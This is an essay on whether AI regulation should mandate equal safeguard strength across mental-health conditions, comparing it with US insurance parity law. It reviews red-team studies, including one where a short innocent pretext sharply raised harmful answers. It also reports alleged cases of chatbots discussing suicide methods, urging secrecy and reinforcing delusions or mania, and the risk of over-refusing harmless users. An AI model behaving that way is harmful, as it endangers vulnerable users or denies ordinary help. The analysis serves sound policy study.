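# Should regulation require AI safeguards to protect equally across harm categories?

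## The question and the background it needs

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now resist most attempts to get harmful answers about suicide and self-harm. The same kinds of attempts often succeed for most other mental health conditions, including eating disorders, substance use and bipolar disorder.

Schoene, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *One Year Later...The Harms Persist, But So Do We!*, drew that conclusion from test conversations designed to get around the models' protections. Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, had found much the same. Not every test gives this ranking, and in *Between Help and Harm* the models did worst on self-harm and suicidal ideation. The evidence that protection is uneven is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact ranking.

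A legislature could forbid uneven safeguards by requiring developers to protect a user with an eating disorder as well as they protect a user who is suicidal. Since 1996, the United States has imposed a similar duty, called mental health parity, on health insurers. Whether AI regulation should copy it depends on what such a duty requires and how developers protect users.

A *safeguard* is anything a developer does to stop a model from causing harm in a conversation, such as training, filters, crisis referrals or age limits. A *harm category* is a type of harm that developers build and test safeguards for, such as suicide, eating disorders or weapons. A *condition* is a harm category that is a mental health problem. A category's *failure rate* is the share of its test conversations in which the model gives a harmful or inadequate response.

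### How developers build a safeguard

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, first builds in protection during training. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that fit human feedback and the company's own idea of how Claude should behave. On its consumer site, Anthropic also adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Rewriting the system prompt is the quickest way to fix a weakness because a developer can do it without retraining the model.

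The next safeguard is the classifier, a smaller AI model that scans a conversation for signs of one kind of trouble. On Anthropic's site, a classifier for suicide and self-harm brings up a banner with helplines when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction that centres on them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says that the system blocks a ChatGPT response when a classifier finds that it violates the model's safety training. ChatGPT is also trained to direct people who express suicidal intent to the 988 line in the United States and to Samaritans in Britain.

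Before release, developers test the model on fixed sets of conversations, which range from a single message to much longer exchanges. The sets include harmless requests because a model can also fail by *over-refusal*, which means refusing or deflecting a request it should have helped with.

Most of the work of building a safeguard is specific to one kind of harm. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) sets out a five-step process for each "priority domain": define the harm, begin to measure it, check the definitions with outside experts, retrain the model and adjust the product, then measure again. As part of this process, the company writes a "taxonomy", a detailed guide to what sensitive conversations in that domain look like and which answers count as good or bad. Both training and testing rely on the taxonomy, so a condition without one has no agreed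 target for training and no standard for scoring the model's answers.

The targets differ considerably from one condition to the next, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows. For self-harm, the company's reviewers count it as an improvement when the model stops suggesting substitutes that clinicians dispute, such as holding ice cubes. For disordered eating, they watch for calorie estimates, which are harmless almost anywhere else but can become a dangerous benchmark for someone who is purging. The system prompt also names a particular eating disorder helpline because another has closed.

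None of that would help with mania. OpenAI gives the example of a user who hasn't slept for two nights and excitedly says they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The message doesn't mention self-harm, so a classifier for suicidal language has nothing to detect. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might treat the remark as playful and reinforce it by showing curiosity.

Some protection carries over between categories. A model with general training against harmful requests will decline many that nobody foresaw, and in Anthropic's tests the system prompt improved behaviour across many categories. But developers have to build the specific protections again for each condition, and they have started with suicide. OpenAI wrote that its first measures "prioritized acute self-harm". It announced only in October 2025 that emotional reliance on the chatbot and non-suicidal emergencies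 would join suicide and self-harm in its standard tests for future models. It had picked psychosis and mania because it considered them relatively common and intense emergencies, and reasoned that its suicide work already covered the most acute form of depression.

Newer safeguards have followed the same order. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry a warning sign from one conversation into a later one, used only for suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Anthropic's written protocol for users at risk covers suicidal ideation, suicide and self-harm. The mental health chapter of its September 2026 system card adds disordered eating, but Anthropic scored the long conversations about suicide and gave those about disordered eating only a qualitative review.

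Annika Schoene, who led the tests described in Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds*, said of the suicide safeguards that companies "could do that for substance use, eating disorders or anything else". The method seems to transfer. When OpenAI worked on psychosis and mania, compliance on its own hard test set rose from 27% to 92% between two versions of GPT-5 released less than two months apart.

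Even so, each added safeguard can flag many harmless messages for every real case, because the conversations in question are so rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in a million. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would find 99 of the 100, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. If every flag led to a refusal, the safeguard would refuse roughly a hundred harmless messages for each one it correctly flagged. Developers reduce this problem by making the response to a flag mild, such as a banner that barely inconveniences the user, or by raising the threshold and missing more real cases. They have to strike that balance separately for every condition.

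### Two kinds of legal duty

A *parity obligation* is a legal duty to protect one category as well as another. It is comparative and sets no absolute level. A *minimum standard* is a duty to reach a fixed level of protection in each category, whatever the level in the others. Suppose the minimum standard allows a failure rate of at most 20%:

- Model A fails in 5% of suicide tests and 15% of eating disorder tests. It meets the minimum standard and breaches the parity obligation.
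- Model B fails in 60% of both. It meets the parity obligation and breaches the minimum standard.

Most people would rather a vulnerable relative used Model A, which illustrates the basic worry about parity as a goal. Parity concerns only the gap between safeguards, and a developer can close that gap by strengthening the weaker ones or by weakening the stronger ones. Reaching equality the second way is known as *levelling down*. A bare parity obligation would allow a developer to comply by weakening its suicide safeguards, which would be perverse.

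Parity is attractive because nobody has to choose an acceptable failure rate. A regulator who wants a minimum standard for bipolar disorder must decide what failure rate is tolerable, and on which test, then defend the figure against developers who call it unreachable and clinicians who call it reckless. Under a parity obligation, the developer's own best work sets the standard. If a company can hold its failures on suicide to 5%, it has at least shown what it can do when it tries. Suicide is then the *reference category*, the one regulators compare the others against.

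The comparison still needs a common measure, which developers do not currently have. Anthropic grades each long test conversation against a rubric written for that risk area, and warns that the scores "should not be compared across categories". A parity obligation would require that comparison. The obstacle is more practical than principled, since a regulator could order tests built to a common rubric, but someone would have to decide how to judge whether a bad answer about insomnia is as bad as one about purging.

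### Mental health parity law, 1996 to 2024

American health plans long covered mental health care on worse terms than physical care, with lower spending caps and fewer permitted visits. Congress and the federal agencies acted in stages to reduce the difference. *Federal Agencies Announce Non-enforcement of 2024 Mental Health Parity Regulations* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker, traces these stages from 2008 onwards.

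- 1996: The Mental Health Parity Act (*the 1996 Act*) barred plans that offered mental health benefits from setting lower annual and lifetime dollar limits for them than for physical care.
- 2008: The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act (*the 2008 Act*) brought in treatment for addiction and extended parity to patients' charges, visit limits and other restrictions.
- 2013: Final regulations told plans how to achieve parity in *non-numerical limits*, meaning restrictions such as prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before treatment) or rules for admitting doctors to a network: the processes and standards behind them had to be comparable for mental and physical care, with no stricter application to mental care.
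- 2021: The Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, required each plan to prepare a *comparative analysis*, a document in which the plan itself must show that its non-numerical limits comply.
- 2024: A new regulation (*the 2024 rule*), which the agencies have since stopped enforcing, told plans to collect and evaluate data on results as well as describe their procedures.

Congress began with the limits that were easiest to compare and spent the following decades on the harder ones. Anyone can read a dollar cap in a policy document and compare it with another. But a regulator needs a plan's files, and a way of judging them, to learn whether its reviewers are stricter with requests for psychiatric care than with requests for surgery. AI safeguards mostly resemble the harder limits, because a training method or a classifier threshold is a design choice inside a company, and no published figure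 measures how strict it is.

### How far the insurance record applies to AI

The record is worth studying for three reasons. First, the duty is comparative, so its history shows what happens when a legislature regulates the difference in protection between categories rather than the level in each. Second, the duty falls on firms that control the evidence. A health plan knows its own denial rates and writes its own comparative analysis, much as an AI developer holds the conversation logs, writes the taxonomies and publishes its own scores. Third, unlike any duty on AI developers, it has existed for nearly thirty years, long enough for Congress to amend it, firms to adapt and researchers to measure what patients gained.

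The analogy with insurance parity law is weakest on the nature of the harm. When an insurer breaks parity law, a patient goes without treatment or pays for it privately, and the remedy is to lift a restriction on coverage. A chatbot may harm a user directly, for instance by teaching someone with anorexia to suppress hunger, and the remedy is usually to add a restriction. Too much restriction can then hurt the people it is meant to protect. A chatbot that shuts down whenever someone mentions food fails a user who wants help with recovery, whereas a plan that covers mental health care more generously than surgery does not wrong psychiatric patients. Any parity obligation for AI would therefore also have to count over-refusal as a failure, and insurance law offers no model for that.

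The comparison also differs. The 2008 Act compares mental health and addiction care, taken together, with medical and surgical care. It does not require a plan to cover bipolar disorder as well as it covers eating disorders. A duty on chatbots would compare conditions with one another, with no obvious outside benchmark like surgery.

AI models also change much faster than insurance policies. Without its system prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful single requests, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Anthropic traced most of the drop to illegal substances and a smaller part to disordered eating. A model can evidently get worse in a few categories between releases without anyone deciding that it should.

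AI regulators have an advantage because outsiders can test AI safeguards more easily than insurance plans. Schoene and her colleagues were able to test finished commercial models without help from the companies, whereas an outsider cannot file hundreds of invented insurance claims to see which ones a plan denies. Developers control the evidence about why their safeguards behave as they do, but they have much less control over evidence of the behaviour itself.

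### The narrow question and the wide one

"Equal protection across harm categories" can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the law would have to require equal protection only among mental health conditions, so that bipolar disorder is covered as well as suicide is. The broad reading extends the requirement to all harm categories, including weapons and cyberattacks.

Developers already treat severe risks and mental health separately. OpenAI assesses cyber, biological and chemical dangers under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for severe risks. It rated two of its August 2026 models "High capability" in those areas, which triggered a dedicated set of safeguards. It lists mental health among its general safety evaluations. Anthropic releases one model in two forms. The public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, some of which are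 relaxed in Claude Mythos 5.1, the version for vetted users. Anthropic knowingly blocks some harmless cybersecurity work to keep a wider safety margin.

Equal failure rates would make little sense across that whole range. A failure rate of 1% might be excellent for advice on insomnia but alarming for help with a biological weapon, where a single failure could kill people who never used the chatbot. A law requiring equal rates would be far too strict for the mildest harms or far too lax for the most severe. A legislature could instead require protection in proportion to the severity of the harm, but that is a different principle from parity and needs its own justification.

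Severity also complicates the narrow question, because some conditions are more dangerous than others. If the more dangerous conditions simply got stronger protection, the case for a parity obligation would be weak. But Cansu Canca, Schoene's co-author, reports that some models were well guarded on gambling and insomnia yet "quite forthcoming" about eating disorders and bipolar disorder, which she considers much more dangerous.

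## What tests show about protection across conditions

Schoene and colleagues tested safeguards on the most conditions of any study, covering 16 from the DSM-5 (the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnoses), including suicide and self-harm. They used four kinds of adversarial attack and classified the results along eight dimensions of harm. The safeguards held reliably only for suicide and self-harm. For other conditions, including eating disorders, substance use disorder and major depression, failure rates were as high as 100%.

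A maximum of 100% describes the worst results and is a poor guide to the typical one. Northeastern University gives a broader figure, an 81% failure rate for each of the newest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. If this figure weights all 16 conditions equally and the models never failed on suicide or self-harm, they failed in about 93% of the conversations on the other fourteen conditions (0.81 × 16 ÷ 14). If they sometimes failed on those two conditions, the rate for the other fourteen would be lower, but still at least 81% as long as suicide and self-harm were better protected.

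Claude refused most often overall, and Grok did as well as Claude Sonnet. Two older models, ChatGPT 4.0 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, complied most consistently. Every model was more likely to fail when the researchers hid the user's intent. The abstract mentions six proprietary models and the university mentions eight chatbots, so it is unclear exactly which ones the 100% refers to.

The same team tried the same four kinds of attack on every condition, so attack style can't easily explain why protection differed between them. Canca's remark about gambling and insomnia indicates that protection also varied among the conditions other than suicide, and not in order of danger. That makes it unlikely that developers simply added safeguards for suicide and left everything else at one low level.

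These failure rates measure how well a model withstands adversarial prompting, so they don't show how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Most people with bulimia are not trying to defeat a safeguard. That matters less than the word "adversarial" suggests, though, because the university reports that very little prompting was enough.

### One set of prompts, three conditions

Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examine fewer conditions more closely in *Beyond Simulations*. They reran four published test sets on six general-purpose models and on Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs four of the six authors, including the lead. That is a good reason to distrust the comparison between Ash and its rivals, but a weaker reason to distrust comparisons between conditions within a rival model, because Slingshot gains little if GPT-5 turns out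 to be worse on eating disorders than on suicide.

The most informative of the four sets comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and covers suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and substance use. The team collected about 1,000 answers per category from Ash and from each GPT model. The shares of harmful answers were as follows:

| Model | Suicide and self-harm | Eating disorders | Substance use |
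|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 58% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 54% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.5% | 35.1% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.2% | 40.1% | 19.8% |
| Kimi K2 | 12.7% | 38.1% | 24.5% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% |

All seven models did worse on eating disorders than on suicide. Six also did worse on substance use than on suicide, but DeepSeek V3 did much better.

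In the suicide category, GPT-5.1 gave a harmful answer 44% of the time, and it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5, in all three categories. Current chatbots therefore handle suicide well only on some tests. Another of the four sets has 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. GPT-5.1 directly answered 79% of the high-risk questions in that set, while DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 3 Flash answered none of them. Nearly all the models held back nearly all the time only on the very highest-risk questions.

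Gemini 3 Flash was safer than GPT-5.1 in every category, but the gap between its suicide and eating disorder results was 32 percentage points, compared with 14 for GPT-5.1. A regulator who looked only at gaps would pursue Gemini first.

When the researchers added a short, innocent-sounding pretext to each prompt, Kimi K2's rate of harmful answers rose from 38.1% to 90.7% on eating disorders and from 12.7% to 58.1% on suicide. Gemini's rate rose from 40.1% to 54% on eating disorders, but only from 8.2% to 10.5% on suicide. Gemini's suicide safeguard therefore appears to be both stronger than its eating disorder safeguard and harder to weaken with a pretext. Kimi's low rate on suicide depended on the prompts having no pretext.

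Ash's low numbers have a drawback, since it directly answered only about 5% of the lowest-risk suicide questions, such as how many Americans die by suicide each year, which the three GPT-5 models always answered.

### When the user asks for nothing forbidden

Refusal tests don't measure whether a model detects that something is wrong when a manic user asks for help with a business plan or a user with anorexia asks about running.

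For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), Common Sense Media worked with psychiatrists from Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI on 13 conditions common among teenagers, using teen accounts where the companies offered them. Some tests used a single clear statement, while in others symptoms emerged gradually over a long exchange, as they tend to in life. The testers judged whether the chatbot recognised that the user might be in danger and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent harm.

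Answers to explicit statements about suicide and self-harm had improved a lot, but in longer conversations all four chatbots missed what the testers called "breadcrumbs", scattered signs of hallucinations, paranoia, mania or disordered eating. They often offered a physical or lifestyle explanation, or pursued a side issue.

However, the list of missed signs also includes self-harm and depressive symptoms. If chatbots overlook self-harm when a teenager only hints at it, the difference in protection depends partly on how explicit the language is and partly on whether the danger is suicide or another condition. Common Sense Media's results don't separate these two factors.

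The same ambiguity affects mPACT, a test for comparing AI models. It was developed by Mpathic, a company that AI labs pay. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), 50 licensed clinicians designed the suicide part, which has 300 role plays of 10 to 15 exchanges each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest on that part for safety and helpfulness combined, and GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful responses. All the models did worse on eating disorders. But the eating disorder part included cues disguised as dieting, discipline or fitness, and Mpathic also found that the models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. The lower scores may therefore reflect a general difficulty with indirect cues rather than weaker protection for eating disorders in particular.

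A fairer comparison would put users with different conditions through the same kinds of conversation and score them all on one scale. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this with SIM-VAIL, a system in which one language model plays a vulnerable user and another scores the chatbot's replies.

Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a fear of abandonment and a constant need for reassurance. Each also had one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, playing down symptoms, relying on the chatbot emotionally or getting help with a risky plan. The team ran each of the 30 resulting profiles three times against each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten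 turns, or earlier if the simulated user judged that it had provoked a failure. The scoring model gave the chatbot 13 risk ratings from 1 to 10, including an overall rating for "concerning behavior".

The researchers also barred the simulated users from asking directly for step-by-step instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A safeguard that recognises forbidden requests would therefore have had few to detect.

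The chatbots behaved worst with users vulnerable to psychosis and mania, somewhat better with depression and insecure attachment, and best with OCD. With psychosis and mania, their behavior also deteriorated faster as the conversation went on. An average for each condition hides a good deal of this change, as well as differences due to the user's aim. For example, OCD was usually the safest profile, but it became riskier when the user sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan.

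Weilnhammer's team proposes that ordinary supportiveness worsens some illnesses. Agreement that would comfort a sad person can reinforce a delusion, and enthusiasm that would please a hobbyist can intensify a user's mania. This plausibly explains why a refusal safeguard would miss the problem, since no single reply has to contain anything forbidden. In a follow-up experiment, the team replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were also safer, and the difference was still detectable after five turns, though it was small, at about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

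As a control, the team simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims. The chatbots' scores were significantly less concerning, so the aims alone, though some were provocative, did not produce the high scores.

None of SIM-VAIL's five profiles is for suicide or eating disorders, so its results show uneven protection among other conditions but not that suicide is the best protected. Its scores are also noisy. Across 488 ratings by 27 clinicians, the scoring model's agreement with an individual clinician was moderate (a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would be perfect), and two clinicians rating the same exchange agreed slightly less (0.41). The model is therefore about as reliable as another clinician, but neither is very reliable on this task. There is also a possible conflict of interest, because one of the research team's affiliations is Microsoft AI, which competes with the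 companies whose models the team tested.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02 across all the vulnerabilities, almost the best possible, but it also played the users. When Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated Claude's test with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both user and judge, Claude's score worsened to 1.9. They take this as evidence that Claude's lead is real, because 1.9 is still better than the runner-up's 3.02 in the main experiment. They may well be right, but the runner-up's score came from the original setup, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

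Common Sense Media found that the same Claude model and three others missed warning signs across conditions. The Claude model was also among those that did less well on eating disorders in mPACT. One could conclude from SIM-VAIL that its protection is even, but from mPACT that it is uneven.

Results can also depend on what graders count as a failure. *Between Help and Harm* assessed how well models respond to a person in crisis and found that they did worst on self-harm and suicidal ideation. It criticized them for formulaic replies and poor handling of indirect signals, among other things. A model can refuse every request for dangerous information and still fail on those grounds. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently didn't refer the user to help. On suicide, then, "well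 protected" seems to mean mainly that the chatbot won't assist with it, and it is less certain whether the chatbot will help the person in crisis.

### Failure in ordinary use

None of the tests so far measures how often real users come to harm. The University of Oxford says this about SIM-VAIL, which deliberately puts chatbots under stress. But OpenAI estimates that about a million users a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, as Northeastern University notes. If the model failed only 1% of these users, that would be 10,000 people a week.

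The second half of the Slingshot study provides the best available evidence from real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues drew 20,000 random conversations with the chatbot Ash, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model read each one several times and flagged 800 for possible suicide or self-harm risk. Ash's classifier had flagged 456 of these. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed a risk in 80 that the classifier had missed. Ash had still offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80. The three failures all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

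As a check on the flagging, clinicians also read 600 conversations picked at random. Six contained a risk of suicide or self-harm, and Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. From this the authors calculate, with 95% confidence, that Ash fails to offer crisis resources when there is such a risk in at most 0.5% of all conversations. That figure is correct, but it makes Ash look more reliable than the evidence shows, because the other 594 conversations contained no such risk. Six successes out of six are statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to 46% in conversations that do.

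Comparing protection across conditions in real use requires searching many conversations, because relevant cases are rare. A standard rule of thumb is that if *n* relevant cases contain no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. Showing that the rate is below 5% therefore takes about 60 relevant cases with no failures. At the rate found among Ash's users, one conversation in 100, clinicians would have to read about 6,000 conversations to find 60 cases. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, so finding 60 of those by random search would take about 600,000 messages.

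Automatic flagging greatly reduces the amount of reading, but someone must first build and check a detector for each condition. Slingshot had one for suicide and self-harm, which are the only harms the audit covers. Wider claims for the method would need testing in other areas, according to the paper. The study therefore provides some evidence about how often one specialist chatbot fails suicidal users in practice, but none about how often it fails people with eating disorders or addictions.

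Slingshot's test sets and SIM-VAIL also differ from real use because the general-purpose models were tested through developer interfaces, without the consumer products' system prompts, banners and other protections. Several of those protections, such as Anthropic's helpline banner and OpenAI's notes between conversations, deal with suicide and self-harm. These tests therefore probably understate how well the consumer products handle suicide, and may understate the gap in protection between suicide and other conditions.

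Developers have also replaced most of the models in these studies, and in SIM-VAIL newer versions were generally safer than older ones, except for Grok. Few of the percentages apply to a chatbot that people use today, so they are best treated as evidence of a pattern.

### How much of the gap comes from the tests

A model's failure rate depends on both its protection and the difficulty of the test. If the questions about eating disorders are subtler than those about suicide, a model with identical protection for both will fail more often on eating disorders. Hardly any study in this area can rule out such a difference in difficulty.

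GPT-5.2 illustrates how large the effect can be. Three of the four test sets in the Slingshot study judged whether its answers were safe or harmful:

- On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly unsafe requests, it gave 2,000 safe answers out of 2,000.
- On the suicide attacks that Schoene and Canca published in 2025, it gave 1,088 safe answers out of 1,100, a failure rate of 1.1%.
- On the prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, it gave harmful answers 29% of the time.

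GPT-5.2's result on suicide varied by up to 29 points depending on the test. On the hardest of these tests, its results on suicide and eating disorders differed by 25 points, so the choice of test mattered at least as much as the choice of condition. Because SimpleSafetyTests pools suicide, self-harm and eating disorders into one category, a regulator who relied on it would see no gap between them, even in a model that shows a wide one on other tests.

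The first two sets are what researchers call saturated: nearly every model passes, so they no longer distinguish good protection from adequate protection. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that fixed sets of questions are vulnerable to this as developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to do well on them. Suicide may have benefited more than other conditions. All four of the sets that Slingshot reran include suicide, two include eating disorders and only one includes substance use. Some of the apparent progress on suicide could be progress on familiar suicide tests. (It need not be. The harder set may simply count milder material as harmful.)

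The choice of what to score can by itself create or remove a gap between conditions. The Slingshot team also counted how often each model suggested a follow-up that encouraged the user to pursue the topic further. GPT-5.2 did this in 90% of its answers on suicide, 91% on eating disorders and 92% on substance use, so by this measure its protection was almost equal across the three but poor in all of them. GPT-5 did it in 20% of its answers on suicide and 65% on eating disorders, a gap of 45 points, compared with six points between its rates of harmful answers.

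Developers' own scores are also hard to compare across conditions. OpenAI's 92% for psychosis and mania comes from a test set that the company deliberately made difficult, so it doesn't show that mania is less well protected than a condition that scores 97% on easier questions. Anthropic warns against comparing its scores across risk areas, and the same caution applies to tests by outsiders.

But some of the difficulty comes from the conditions themselves, not from how the test was written. Eating disorders often look like dieting, and mania often looks like good spirits. If a chatbot fails more people with eating disorders because their illness is harder to recognise, they are still less protected than suicidal users who state their intentions. A test that removed every such difference would be fair to the developer but would not reflect real differences between users. Test designers have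 to decide which differences in difficulty to remove, and that decision depends partly on what they think developers owe people whose symptoms are easy to miss.

Test difficulty also can't explain all the existing results, because different models have faced identical prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers to the suicide prompts at similar rates, 12% and 8.2%, but on the eating disorder prompts the rates were 18% and 40.1%. Harder prompts would have been harder for both models, so the most likely explanation for the large gap is weaker protection in Gemini. DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 had nearly the same rate on suicide, 12.5% and 12.7%, but differed widely on substance use, at 4.1% and 24.5%. SIM-VAIL similarly found that the two Grok models behaved much like the others with OCD but far worse with mania.

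This method can't show how much of GPT-5's six-point gap is due to harder questions. But it gives good evidence that Gemini 3 Flash had a particular weakness on eating disorders, and that Kimi K2 had one on substance use that DeepSeek V3 did not share.

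## Is uneven protection a failure of governance?

Gemini 3 Flash's weakness on eating disorders is hard to attribute to the test, but that doesn't mean Google did anything wrong. Uneven protection has three plausible explanations, and each predicts something different about what companies did and when.

- *Neglect*: companies fixed what lawsuits and the press punished. Improvements should then follow bad publicity, and easy failures should survive wherever publicity is missing.
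- *Deliberate priority*: companies began with suicide because a death can't be undone. They should then have ranked the harms in advance and worked their way down the list.
- *Difficulty*: a question about dieting is usually harmless, whereas a question about suicide methods rarely is. Work on eating disorders should then bring slow progress, or progress at the price of many refused harmless requests.

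### The Raine lawsuit

The usual evidence for neglect is the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that the chatbot discussed suicide methods with Adam, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note.

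OpenAI denies responsibility. It said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

The complaint provides a useful history of one safeguard, whoever is right about the cause of his death. From July 2022 to May 2024, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content, which included suicide, cutting and eating disorders. The rule treated suicide and eating disorders equally, at least on paper, and a flat refusal required little knowledge of either.

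In May 2024 OpenAI replaced that rule with its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It required models to stay in the conversation, let the user feel heard and offer crisis resources. The Raines allege that in February 2025 OpenAI also removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. They believe both changes sacrificed safety for engagement. The first change can be read more charitably, since a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to.

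The family's complaint also says that the model categorically refused requests for copyrighted material but was told only to "take extra care" with suicide. Copyright holders were already suing OpenAI, so this difference fits the idea that safeguards are stronger where a company faces more legal risk. The comparison is also an argument from parity, made in an ordinary liability suit.

### What the order of events suggests

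Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) noted that OpenAI published its post on planned safeguard improvements the day the Raines sued. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September and an improved default model on 3 October. The timing suggests that OpenAI was reacting to the lawsuit.

But the Raines' lawsuit can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI already had standard tests for suicide and self-harm. When it launched GPT-5, nearly three weeks before the suit, it also announced work on better tests for emotional distress, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

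Press coverage may have mattered more than lawsuits. In June 2025 *The New York Times* reported on people whom ChatGPT had drawn into delusions, and in August it reported that the chatbot had convinced Allan Brooks he had made a great mathematical discovery. The October update covered delusions and mania. Brooks sued in November, after the update, and a California court order, *Order Re* (2026), lists his case alongside the Raines'.

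Eating disorders fit this pattern less well. The Center for Countering Digital Hate published a critical report on AI and eating disorders in August 2023, yet OpenAI did not include eating disorders among the priorities it announced two years later. Bad publicity may prompt a company to act only when it involves deaths or psychiatric emergencies, but qualifications like this let the neglect explanation fit almost anything.

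The next year or two should better test whether companies mainly fix what gets them sued, because the lawsuits are spreading to new harms. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, July 2026) reported about two dozen suits over suicide and other harms, with lawyers expecting 50 or more. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists violence, suicide, dangerous medical advice and delusions among the alleged harms but doesn't mention eating disorders. If companies do respond mainly to lawsuits, protection should now improve for delusions and medical advice while eating disorders lag behind.

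### How far priority and difficulty explain the gap

OpenAI says it prioritized psychosis and mania because of their frequency and intensity, and that the clinicians it consulted agreed with the choice. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suicide risk is therefore both more common in its data and more often fatal, so a company that could fix only one problem would sensibly start with suicide.

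The same post has no estimate for eating disorders or substance use, even though the argument from irreversibility applies to them too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted about 105,000 deaths from drug overdose in 2023 and about 49,000 from suicide, with a small overlap. Anorexia has one of the highest death rates of any psychiatric illness. A chatbot may add less to the danger of an overdose than to the danger of a suicide, but a company making that argument would need evidence, and OpenAI's stated reasons don't address it.

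Some harms are harder to guard against than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in five people who ask about suicide methods is at risk, compared with one in 200 who ask how to eat less. For each person at risk, refusing everyone would then turn away four harmless users in the suicide category and 199 in the dieting category. Good intentions can't remove that difference, because it comes from who asks the question.

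Drugs pose a similar problem. Anthropic found that the model behind Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, kept giving specific guidance on illegal substances when it judged the user would take them anyway. This advice, known as harm reduction, can save a life or make drug use easier, and Anthropic calls the line between the two "genuinely difficult to draw".

However, suicide isn't as easy a case as this explanation requires. Anthropic writes that users' intentions in conversations about suicide and self-harm are often ambiguous too. Clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI on suicide, emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. That range would probably be wider if good answers about mania were far harder to recognise than good answers about suicide.

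Progress has also been quick where companies tried. On OpenAI's tests, the share of acceptable answers changed as follows between the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5:

| Test | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm: user's intent | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Threatening harassment | 65.3% | 70.6% |

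The two scores that rose most were for problems that OpenAI had just decided to work on. Part of the rise comes from the tests themselves, because OpenAI wrote them around cases that its existing models got wrong, and almost any new model would do better on those. The scores also count only unsafe answers, so a model could score well by refusing every cheerful user who mentions a business plan. The difficulty explanation predicts this kind of excessive refusal. Even so, the mania score rose 65 points in seven weeks, which suggests that the earlier failures were due more to lack of attention than to technical difficulty.

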